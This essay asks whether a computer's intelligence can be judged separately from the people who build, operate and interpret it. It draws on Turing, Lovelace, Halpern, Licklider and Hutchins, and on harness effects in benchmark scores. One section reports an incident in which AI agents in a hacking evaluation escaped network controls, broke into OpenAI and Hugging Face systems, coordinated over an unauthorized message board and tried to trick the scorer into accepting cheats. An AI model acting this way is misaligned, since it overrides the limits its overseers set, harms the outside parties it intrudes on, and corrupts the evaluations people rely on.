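# Judging a computer's intelligence apart from the people who run it

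## The question and the parts people play in a computer's work

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or finding the fault in a program. Engineers build these machines, someone starts them and gives them a task, someone may correct them as they work, and someone reads the result and judges whether it is good. So when a computer produces good work, it is fair to ask how much of the intelligence behind it was the computer's.

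Some people conclude that the machine has no intelligence of its own and that we can only judge the person and the machine together. Others hold that a careful tester can isolate and measure the machine's contribution. Which view seems right depends a good deal on the machine being considered.

### A calculator, a chatbot and an agent

A shopkeeper enters 347 × 28 into a pocket calculator and reads off 9,716. The calculator did the multiplication, faster and more reliably than almost anyone could. The shopkeeper saw that she needed to multiply, chose the two numbers, and knew that the answer was an amount of money. Engineers had already built the method of multiplying into the circuits.

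According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Artificial Intelligence*, how intelligent a machine seems depends partly on whether its work is intellectual and partly on how far it runs on its own. By that standard, a calculator is a better candidate than an electric carving knife, which does no intellectual work, or an abacus, whose beads a person has to slide. Still, few people would call a calculator intelligent. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) try to define intelligence for any kind of machine, and they note that some human intelligence tests include arithmetic. Arithmetic is trivial for a machine, so success at it is no real test of the machine's intelligence.

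A chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose a tenant asks one what a clause in her lease means, and it composes a paragraph that nobody had written before. She notices that it has confused landlord and tenant, points this out, and gets a better answer. The program wrote both answers, but the second was better partly because of her correction. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) write that ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, can generate responses and solve problems independently within a conversation, but needs a person to start each task and verify the output.

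Suppose a programmer gives an AI agent one instruction, to rewrite an old program in a newer programming language, and goes home. Overnight the agent reads the files, rewrites them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. In the morning the program works, and her only visible contribution was that instruction.

Work on that scale happens, but most use is much smaller. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, mentions systems of several agents that run for hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

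From the calculator to the agent, the person does less and less while the machine is running, but the work people did beforehand does not decrease in the same way. With the agent, even describing what they built takes some effort.

### Model, harness, agent, benchmark

A *model* is the mathematical function that training produces. It has a great many numerical settings, which a computer adjusts until the function's outputs fit the training data. A language model takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows, and it does nothing between requests.

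A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and controls when the model is called. If the model's output contains a request to run a command, the harness runs the command and passes the result back as new input. An *agent* is a model connected to tools in this way and run in a loop, so that it takes many actions towards a goal. The same model can look very different in two harnesses. The programmer's overnight helper was a model and a harness together, and any credit for the night's work goes to both. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about testing, that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

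A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, with known answers or an agreed way of checking answers, that testers can give to every system. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress because they are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them. He also warns that builders who know the tasks in advance can prepare a system specifically for them.

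### Five parts that people play

People build and train the machine, start it, operate it, interpret its output, and choose which results to report. One person can play several of these parts, and the shopkeeper does everything except build the machine.

| Part | Calculator | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and training | Engineers put the method of multiplying into circuits | Engineers train a model and tune its answers | Engineers train a model and supply a harness with tools |
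| Starting | Someone presses the keys | Someone sends a message | Someone gives an instruction or sets a timer |
| Operating | Someone chooses every operation | Someone rephrases, corrects and asks again | Someone approves steps or interrupts, or stays away for hours |
| Interpreting | Someone knows the figure is a price | Someone judges whether the answer is true | Someone checks that the finished work does its job |
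| Selecting | Hardly matters, since the answer never varies | Someone passes on the best of several answers | Someone reports the runs that succeeded |

**Building and training.** Chollet imagines an engineer who writes a chatbot by listing an answer for every possible query. The program may perform well, but "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". Programs that learn from data are a less clear case. He allows that they may be intelligent, but points out that builders can produce skill with enough training data, much as they can by writing in the answers. His example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than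 100. Much of its apparent general cleverness at the game came from dense coverage of situations that its builders had arranged for it to meet.

The *operator* is the person who starts a system, sets its task, and steers or corrects it while it works. The same person usually starts and operates a system, but the two roles can involve very different amounts of work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, needs people to start and end its games but chooses its moves without human oversight. The person who starts a game therefore contributes nothing to the moves.

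**Operating.** *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) tries to measure this part across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Each human message set off around ten actions by the agent. Skill in operating mattered too. In a comparison that held the kind and value of the work constant, sessions in which the person seemed a novice at the subject ended in verified success 15% of the time, against 28 to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or above.

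These figures need some care because Anthropic's own model read the transcripts and attributed the decisions, and because the count treats every decision as equally important. A person who makes one decision in fifty may have made the one that saved the project. Still, the gap between novices and everyone else is good evidence that a few short messages can contribute a lot to the work.

The *interpreter* is the person who reads the output, decides what it means and judges whether it is right. An agent may print "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation, so somebody has to check the database or write a program that does. The verdict can also depend on who judges. In one test about booking a flight, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test marked this as a failure, but Anthropic's engineers thought the result was better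 for the customer than the expected one.

Language models give different outputs on different tries, so a person who selects which tries to show can change the apparent result without changing the machine. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its tries and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends the first figure where one success is enough, and the second where customers need the agent to work every time. Either figure is honest if the reader knows which one is being reported. When a demonstration shows only the best of three tries and doesn't mention the other two, a person's judgement in choosing that try is wrongly credited to the machine.

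### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about these cases tend to mix three questions: whether the machine has any intelligence of its own, whether anyone can measure its share of a joint result, and whether engineers should make machines that need people less. Answering one does little to answer the others.

People disagree about whether machines have intelligence of their own. In February 2026, four academics from philosophy, linguistics and computer science argued in *Nature* that they do (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". *Turing cycles* (2026), a critical reply, disputes some details of the argument but objects more to the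 question itself. It also criticizes the four for slipping from "general intelligence" to the loaded term "artificial general intelligence". Other doubters rely on the inertness claim, that a computer does nothing of its own accord because people must start it, instruct it and give its output meaning.

Even if Chen and colleagues are right, nobody would yet know how to divide the credit for a particular piece of work. Two songwriters can both be obviously talented, and it may still be impossible to say how much of a song each contributed. People can also measure the contribution of something that has no intelligence. A shop, for example, can work out how many minutes its calculators save without supposing that calculators think.

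Whether machines *should* need people less is a question about what is useful and safe. A thermostat runs for years unattended, but that does not make it intelligent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a system gains autonomy only as people direct and oversee it less often or less firmly. Someone could therefore think a machine is highly intelligent and, for that reason, want people to supervise it closely.

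### What "intelligence" will mean

A usable definition of intelligence has to apply to both machines and people. Legg and Hutter condensed about 70 earlier definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." (By "agent" they mean anything that acts, including a dog or a person.) *On the universal definition of intelligence*, a 2026 survey, ranks this among the definitions closest to consensus. Under this definition, intelligence is success across many kinds of task, and it comes in degrees. The calculator does badly by this measure because it succeeds at only one kind of task, and we can judge that without settling anything about the shopkeeper.

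Legg and Hutter also give a mathematical version, which adds up a system's performance over environments, weighting each by its complexity. No program can compute their measure of complexity exactly, so the formula works better as a definition than as a test.

An old thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block illustrates a drawback of this definition. He imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would count as intelligent if it succeeded across a wide enough range of environments, however it worked inside. Chollet would credit whoever filled in the table, because he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account the knowledge and practice a system began with. Success across many tasks is easier to observe, and it will do as a working definition if we record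 separately what the builders put in.

Consciousness is a separate question from intelligence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intelligence, which involves representing things and reasoning about them, from sentience, which involves felt qualities such as pain. Philosophers disagree about whether either can exist without the other. Legg and Hutter consider consciousness only where it measurably affects performance, and anyone judging a machine's abilities may do the same.

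### Capability and autonomy

*Capability* is what a system can do under given conditions, whether or not anyone allows it to act alone. *Autonomy* is how much a system does and decides without a person stepping in. A machine that chose its own final goals would be autonomous in a stronger sense. The overnight agent was not autonomous in this sense, because the programmer gave it its goal.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an AI system's autonomy from 0 (it acts only as a person dictates) to 5 (it does everything without oversight). They separately grade its generality, the breadth of tasks it can handle. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality, because it plays only one game. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, because it only drives. If intelligence is success across many kinds of task, ChatGPT-3.5 has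 the best claim to it of the three, although it depends on people the most.

People may also give a system less freedom than it could use. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Among all users, the longest stretches of unattended work lengthened steadily that autumn, without a jump at each new model. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The models improved over the same months, so the staff figures could reflect growing trust, growing ability or both. The steady lengthening is better evidence, because improvements in ability alone should have produced jumps.

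### The order of the steps

Keeping these things apart gives a judgement of a computer's intelligence a natural order:

1. Decide whether needing to be started and instructed counts against the machine at all. If it does, there is nothing left to measure.
2. Choose which system is under judgement: the model, the agent, or the human-computer system, meaning a person and a computer at work on one task.
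3. List what people contributed, including anything they did not disclose.
4. Check that the reader of the output is not supplying the intelligence.
5. Compare the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together.
6. Measure how far the machine gets without help.
7. Set how much the machine may do without a person, given what it can do and what its mistakes would cost.
8. Decide whether anyone should build general AI to be autonomous.

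## Decide whether needing to be started and instructed counts against the machine

If depending on people shows that a computer has no intelligence, there is no point in trying to measure its share of anything. The inertness claim would give that result. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. A computer acts only when people start it and tell it what to do.
2. Anything that acts only when others start it and tell it what to do has no intelligence of its own.
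3. So a computer has no intelligence of its own, and any intelligence in its work belongs to people.

People who make the claim often add that a computer's output means nothing until someone reads it. That is a separate argument, and the two premises have to be defended without it.

### Where the claim comes from

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. In Note G she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In an earlier note she pointed out that it could solve a problem nobody had solved before, provided that someone knew which operations to carry out. So she accepted that the engine could produce answers people didn't have, but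 denied that it could come up with the method.

In *The Trouble with the Turing Test* (The New Atlantis, 2006), the essayist Mark Halpern turned this into a general case against thinking machines. He imagines a man who owns the only copy of the first table of sines (a function used in trigonometry). The man knows no mathematics, but he can sell anyone the sine of any angle at once, and his customers take him for a brilliant mathematician, although whoever compiled the table did the thinking. Halpern believes the same is true of every computer. "Machine intelligence is really in the past," he writes, because some brilliant person found a way to preserve a fragment of intelligent action in an object. He would call a machine intelligent only if it became truly independent of its makers' genius, which he thinks will probably never happen.

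In a later essay for The American Scholar, Halpern reads Lovelace's sentence as two claims: a computer can do *only* what we know how to order it to do, and it can do *all* of it. He thinks people overlook the "all". Computers do more impressive things over time because people devise better algorithms (step-by-step procedures), while the computer does what it always did. He applies the same reasoning to responsibility. At a Senate hearing in 1984, officials said that a planned missile defence might have to act too fast for anyone to consult the president, and both sides argued about whether the president or the computer should decide. Halpern thinks they should have asked whether the president would give his orders on the spot or have programmers store them in advance.

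The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had more practical reasons. In *The First Church of Robotics*, a New York Times article from August 2010, he wrote that we see machines and ourselves more clearly when we think of computers as "inert, passive tools". IBM had recently shown a machine built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Lanier suggested that the public would have better understood how to use the technology if IBM had called it a new kind of search engine. He described robots that teach children languages as "high-tech puppetry", because the children make the conversation work and essentially teach themselves. His main concern was that we increasingly thought of people as computers. He also wrote that the idea of artificial intelligence lets people avoid accountability by pretending that machines can take on human responsibility.

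Lanier may be right on both points, but neither shows that computers lack intelligence. We could stop thinking of people as computers without deciding what computers can do. A farmer is responsible for what his dog does to a neighbour's sheep, but that doesn't mean the dog is stupid. The *Jeopardy!* machine could be a search engine and still have some intelligence. Halpern's sine table is a more direct argument, but it depends on whether computers are like the table.

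### Turing on surprise and on teaching

A table of sines contains only values that somebody has already worked out, but many programs do more than that. Halpern says that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, analysed every position from scratch, so nobody had worked out its moves beforehand. He would reply that people had still worked out the method. Does a machine deserve any credit for working out the consequences of someone else's method?

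The British mathematician Alan Turing took up Lovelace's objection twice in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). His first reply was that she had seen no evidence of a machine that could "think for itself", but that her remark did not rule one out, as the physicist Douglas Hartree had pointed out. Turing added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any machine of the same broad type that could think for itself.

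Halpern calls this reply "shabby" because he thinks Lovelace obviously meant that the engine could do *only* what we order. He is probably right about what she meant, and Turing later paraphrased her that way. But Turing's reply doesn't depend on whether she meant "only", because she could have meant it and still been wrong about machines she never saw.

Turing then considered another version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he calculated too hastily what they would do and got it wrong. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He replied that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine.

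The critics have the stronger argument here. Surprise depends on what the observer expected, and someone who guesses badly enough will be surprised by a pocket calculator. In answering a different objection, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It replied to any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict new replies from the old ones. Nobody would call that program intelligent just because its replies were hard to predict.

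Turing also made a better point, which does not depend on anyone's surprise. He thought people underestimated machines because they wrongly assumed that once you know a fact, you know everything that follows from it, which would leave no merit in "the mere working out of consequences". Someone who has learned the rules of chess has everything needed to work out the best move in any position, but usually can't find it. Finding good consequences among a huge number of bad ones is a large part of what we admire in a chess player or a mathematician, even though neither invented the rules.

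Turing's other reply concerns machines that learn. A machine that responds once to an idea and then goes quiet is like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing asked whether a machine could be more like a nuclear pile above its critical size, in which one incoming neutron sets off a growing reaction. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He predicted that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and thought this would make it strange to say that the machine could do only what we know how to order it to do.

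Modern systems fit this description quite well. Halpern explains that engineers train a program to recognize cats by giving it thousands of pictures, testing it on new ones, and having the computer strengthen the settings that helped and weaken those that didn't. The engineers know how to order the computer to make each adjustment, but not how to order it, step by step, to recognize a cat. If they did, they could write that program directly. Lovelace's sentence is therefore still true of the training procedure, but not of the trained program, which does something its makers did not know how to order.

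Halpern answers that investigators are already working out what happens inside such programs, and that when they succeed we will see "just more software". This standard would also count against people. If brain scientists learned exactly how a person recognizes a cat, we would not conclude that she had never really recognized one. Turing compared the search for the real mind to peeling an onion. We remove each part of the mind that we can explain mechanically, and perhaps we will eventually reach a skin with nothing in it.

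Turing admitted that his analogies of the nuclear pile and the onion were not convincing arguments, and called them "recitations tending to produce belief". Chollet pointed out that builders can produce skill with enough training data, so learning doesn't settle how much credit a machine deserves either. But training shows that a machine can be more than a table its makers filled in.

### One standard for people and machines

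In a debate with the computer scientist William Rapaport at a philosophy conference in 1991, the philosopher Larry Hauser insisted that any test used to deny that a machine thinks must also apply to people. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) reproduces the debate. Hauser argues that calculating is thinking and that his pocket calculator, Cal, calculates, so Cal thinks. He knows that most people will reject this conclusion, and he asks them to say which premise is false.

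One objection is that Cal lacks autonomy, because computers "can only do what we tell them". Hauser asks how anyone knows that people do better. If the evidence is our inner sense of freedom, each of us has it only about ourselves and can't tell whether anyone else thinks. Without that inner sense, he sees no way to show that even our own acts are free. The objector would have to prove that some human acts are free in a strong sense and that no computer's acts are or ever could be.

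Rapaport agrees. If the objection means that a machine's abilities are determined by its physical make-up and program, he replies, "So are we!" Either people and machines can both think or neither can. If it means that programmers can always predict what their machines will do, he thinks it is false. On many calculators, for example, you can raise a number to a power by pressing the multiplication key once and then the equals key repeatedly. Manuals often don't mention this feature, which simply follows from how the designers made the keys work.

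Rapaport and Hauser disagree about what Hauser has proved. Rapaport says that Cal has one mental ability and so thinks only in a minimal sense, not in the full sense that requires all or most of the abilities people have. Among other things, Cal can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers. Hauser replies that "thinking" has only one sense, and that things can think more or less, just as Lake Michigan and a glass contain water in the same sense but in different amounts. He adds that if thinking required the full human range of abilities, his cat would not think either.

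Hauser's challenge about free will does not refute the inertness claim, which someone can make without mentioning free will. Anyone can see who switched on a machine and who told it what to do, just as we can know whether a manager asked for a piece of work without looking into her employee's mind. But Hauser's demand for a single standard still applies. If needing to be started and instructed shows that a machine has no intelligence, it should show the same about people who need this too.

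### The sleeper, the employee and the child

An engineer's alarm wakes her, and she gets up and finds a fault in a bridge design. Without the alarm, she would have slept through the morning. Nobody credits the alarm clock with finding the fault or thinks less of the engineer for needing it.

She would have woken up eventually, while a computer that is switched off stays off unless a timer starts it. Some agents already wake on a timer, including some on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If needing a switch showed a lack of intelligence, adding a timer would supply the missing intelligence, which is absurd. So needing a switch doesn't count against a computer's intelligence, and an agent that starts itself every morning is no more intelligent than the same agent started by hand.

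Needing instructions matters more than needing to be started. A manager can ask a clerk to copy forty addresses onto envelopes or to find a cheaper warehouse. The second instruction is no longer than the first, but the clerk must decide where to look, how to weigh rent against transport, and when to stop looking. He follows orders in both cases, but we learn much more about his intelligence from the warehouse search because he has to work out more of it himself.

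We can judge machines in the same way. The shopkeeper chose every operation her calculator performed, while the programmer gave an agent one instruction and left it to rewrite a program overnight. Most real work falls between these two cases. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it.

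Halpern would say that the programmer's single instruction is misleading, because the computer turns every instruction into millions of simple operations on ones and zeros and merely carries them out. But no single nerve cell in the clerk's brain knows what a warehouse is, so if being built from simple steps ruled out intelligence, the clerk wouldn't be intelligent either. Dependence on instructions is a matter of degree, so someone judging the machine needs to know how much its instructions left open.

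Parents give a child language, arithmetic, manners and many of her opinions. When she wins a mathematics prize at sixteen, her parents and teachers deserve some of the credit, but nobody says the intelligence was theirs. Turing asked who could be certain that their own "original work" was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Having human makers doesn't settle whether a machine is intelligent either. In *The Annotation Game*, a commentary on Turing's paper, Harnad suggests that a machine is anything that works by cause and effect, including toasters, oysters and human beings, and he considers it obviously irrelevant whether people built it.

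The comparison with the child is weaker than the other two. Parents don't design their daughter's brain, and they can't show her 45,000 years of games, as OpenAI's engineers did with their Dota 2 program. Someone who learns a skill from a little teaching shows more intelligence than someone who needs an enormous amount. So we should consider how much teaching a machine needed when we measure its intelligence, but needing to be taught is no reason to refuse to measure it.

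### When agents did what nobody asked

Halpern wrote around 2020 that the computer "never rebels, never initiates any new action". In July 2026 a group of AI agents did something nobody had asked them to do.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had assigned.

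Three outside researchers investigated what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe agents coordinating an attack over several days through an unauthorized message board. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the board and that they also made sustained efforts to trick the evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats.

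People still launched the runs, designed the evaluation, relaxed some of the usual safeguards and gave the agents their aim. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI said the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Halpern answers cases like this by saying that robots will do exactly what we have told them to do, which may not be what we want. The inertness claim fails however we read "what we told them to do". If the phrase covers every possible way of reaching a target, including ways that people had put up barriers to prevent, then the agents did only what they were told. But so did a sales manager who was told to raise this quarter's figures and thought of bribing a customer, and he doesn't lack intelligence. If the phrase covers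 only what people actually asked for, the agents did something else, and it is false that computers act only on instructions.

The agents did not all behave alike. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage about one agent that decided not to take part. This agent had written that another agent was probably uploading malicious data.

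Acting without being asked is not in itself a sign of intelligence, since a computer virus spreads without anyone asking each copy to. The agents' days of coordination towards a goal are better evidence, because the agents had to find and combine many steps that nobody had laid out for them.

Outsiders' knowledge of the incident is also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Yet OpenAI says the behaviour emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. That earlier period would tell us most about where the behaviour came from, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of it.

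### Where the final goals come from

A final goal is something that a person or a machine pursues for its own sake. The sales manager wanted the bribe to work so that his figures would rise, and he wanted better figures so that he would keep his job. If we keep asking why, we may reach something he simply wants, such as a secure life for his family. If we ask the same about the agents, we soon reach the evaluation, which people wrote.

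It is less clear whether we should stop there, because the accounts of the attack fit two explanations. The agents may have pursued their task without regard for its limits. Or training may have left them with a lasting tendency to seek high scores by any available means, whatever the task. In that case they would have a goal that nobody meant to give them, although they would not have chosen it.

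Hauser's demand for one standard also applies to goals. Nobody chooses all of their final goals from nothing. Hunger and affection come from evolution, and much of the rest comes from our upbringing. If intelligence required goals with no outside source, no human would have it.

Someone who still sees an important difference could point out that people can examine the goals they grew up with and sometimes give them up. A daughter of bankers may decide that money does not matter much and become a nurse. Rapaport makes a more modest version of this point when he complains that a calculator can't set its own problems. Reconsidering one's goals is an ability, so testers could look for it in a machine, although it would be hard to tell a considered change of goals from one produced by training or a prompt.

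Engineers can retrain a model to pursue a different goal, while nobody can change a person's goals so directly. This difference reflects people's power over the machine and doesn't count against its intelligence. If a hypnotist could give a chemist a new ambition, the chemist would be no worse at chemistry.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as how well something achieves goals in many environments, regardless of who chose the goals. A machine can therefore have intelligence of its own by their definition while working entirely on other people's goals, as many employees do. Someone who thinks intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having can fairly say that such a machine would lack part of it. It remains an open question whether present models have any of this ability, and a separate one whether anyone should want them to have it.

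## Choose which system is being judged

When a student uses a calculator in an arithmetic exam, the mark shows how well the student and the calculator did together. A student who gets the same mark without a calculator has done something different. Likewise, an AI system's score reflects everything that helped the system earn it, so anyone judging a machine first has to decide what they are counting as part of it.

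People usually judge the model alone, the model with its harness, or the human-computer system, which includes the person. Nobody can test a model without a harness, because some software has to send it questions and collect its answers. "The model alone" therefore means the model in a very simple harness, preferably the same one testers use for competing models.

### One model with two scores

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began to release its model GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of benchmarks that Chollet began in 2019, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score takes into account how many moves a system needs compared with human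 players, so 62.7% is not simply the share of games that Astra finished.

The two harnesses differed in what they let the model remember. At each move, a model has only what the harness sends it. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, carried forward notes Astra had selected. The Provider Adapter used features OpenAI had designed for its own models. It preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and condensed long records so they would fit.

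OpenAI had complained about this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness threw away the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model then had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped its oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize later ran Astra both ways and found a large gap in the same direction.

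Astra has no single "real" score. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the equipment its maker built for it. It may also be fairer for comparing Astra with people, since they remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize believes a truly general system should be able to manage with its own visible notes.

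ARC Prize tested Astra at several reasoning settings, and the difference between the two scores changes a great deal from one setting to another. Subtracting one score from the other therefore doesn't give a single figure for the harness's share.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
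| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

So no fixed share of the 99.9% belongs to the harness, much as no fixed share of a rectangle's area is due to its width. We can say what happens when someone changes the harness but not the model, which is enough for most purposes. We can also look at what the harness supplied. The Provider Adapter gave Astra back its own earlier reasoning, which is quite different from giving it the rules of the games.

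ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For one maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who played the games could not run code and had no scratch pad.

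Comparisons mislead when they draw the system's boundary in different places. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread after the launch, and TNW admits it published this comparison too. Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but much of the advertised gap came from the change of harness.

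### A teacher books some coaches

No person helped Astra during its games. In most work somebody does help, and several traditions count that person as part of the system being judged. A small example will show what each tradition gets right.

A teacher has to take 1,000 pupils to a museum in coaches with 48 seats. She divides 1,000 by 48 on a pocket calculator, which shows 20.833333, and she books 21 coaches. Did the calculator do the division, or did she do it with the calculator's help? And who solved the problem?

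The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider would have called this a "mechanically extended man", in which a person supplies the initiative and direction and the machine only extends what he can do. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped for a closer partnership, modeled on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive for long without the other. People would set the goals, think of hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and draw the graphs.

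Licklider expected the contributions of the person and the computer to blend so completely in many operations that they would be hard to separate. If a commander and a computer both find relevant precedents for a decision, and the computer then recommends what the commander was already inclined to do, it is hard to say whose decision it was. He thought the contributions would remain partly separable in other operations.

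In 1957 he also tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating, and plotting graphs. He acknowledged that one man's record of himself does not prove much. But he also noticed that, to an embarrassing extent, he had been choosing problems by whether the clerical work was manageable. This makes it harder to divide the credit, because a machine that takes over the clerical work may change which problems a person attempts, and a log of who carried out each step would not show that contribution.

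Still, Licklider thought that people could judge more than the partnership. In the same paper, he reported that a program proved geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. He also conceded that machines alone would probably do most of the thinking in the distant future, and said that the partnership might last 10 years or 500.

### The person and her tools

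In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory later developed the computer mouse, considered a wider system made up of a trained person and their tools, language and methods. To show how much of what we think of as natural ability depends on tools, he and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly, less precisely and in bigger letters, and their arms got tired. Engelbart suspected that a civilization with only brick-sized pencils would have kept different records and carried out fewer long calculations.

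Engelbart then looked for the source of a computer's intelligence. A programmer can explain a complicated job as a set of simpler functions, an engineer can explain those as circuits, and a physicist can explain the circuits as the behaviour of matter. No single part at any of these levels is the source of the intelligence. He concluded that it comes from how the parts are organized, and he believed that human intelligence comes from the organization of nerve cells in the same way. When a person uses good tools well, the intelligence of the result belongs to the whole system of person and tools.

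This is a good reason to judge the whole, but the largest whole isn't the only one worth judging. A brain is an organized whole, and so is a computer. If organization is what matters, we can examine the computer's organization without including the person who switched it on.

Engelbart provided a way to do this. He divided the processes people use into those that happen entirely within a person, those that a tool carries out without human intervention, and composites of the two. He thought every composite process ultimately breaks down into human and tool processes. In the coach problem, the teacher worked out that she needed to divide and round up, and the calculator divided 1,000 by 48 to get 20.833333. Working out how many coaches to book was a composite process, so the credit for it belongs to the pair, though the calculator can be credited with the division.

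### What a ship's crew knows

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins reported his study of how a team navigated a US Navy ship. Near land, the team worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the ship measured the directions of landmarks and reported them by telephone. Another sailor wrote the directions in a log, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart to find where they crossed. No one person did the whole calculation, and much of the necessary knowledge was already in the chart, put there by surveyors the crew had never met.

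The main compass once failed as the ship was entering harbour, and the crew had to make extra corrections by hand. After much confusion, they settled into a new division of the work that nobody had planned as a whole. Hutchins considered this a case of the team learning, which would have been hard to see if he had tested the sailors one by one.

Hutchins used the ship to accuse his own field of a mistake. *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, his guide to the book's final chapter, describes the mistake as assuming that a social and cultural system has the same mental properties as the people in it. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, he calls it a "fundamental category error".

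The accusation applies to early AI because of where the idea of a computer came from. Turing based his imaginary machine on a person doing sums with pencil and paper according to fixed rules. The symbols were on the paper, and the person worked on them with eyes and hands. The machine therefore copied what the person, the paper and the rules did together. Researchers later used the computer as a model of what goes on inside a person's head, which in Hutchins's view credited one part of the system with what the whole system had done.

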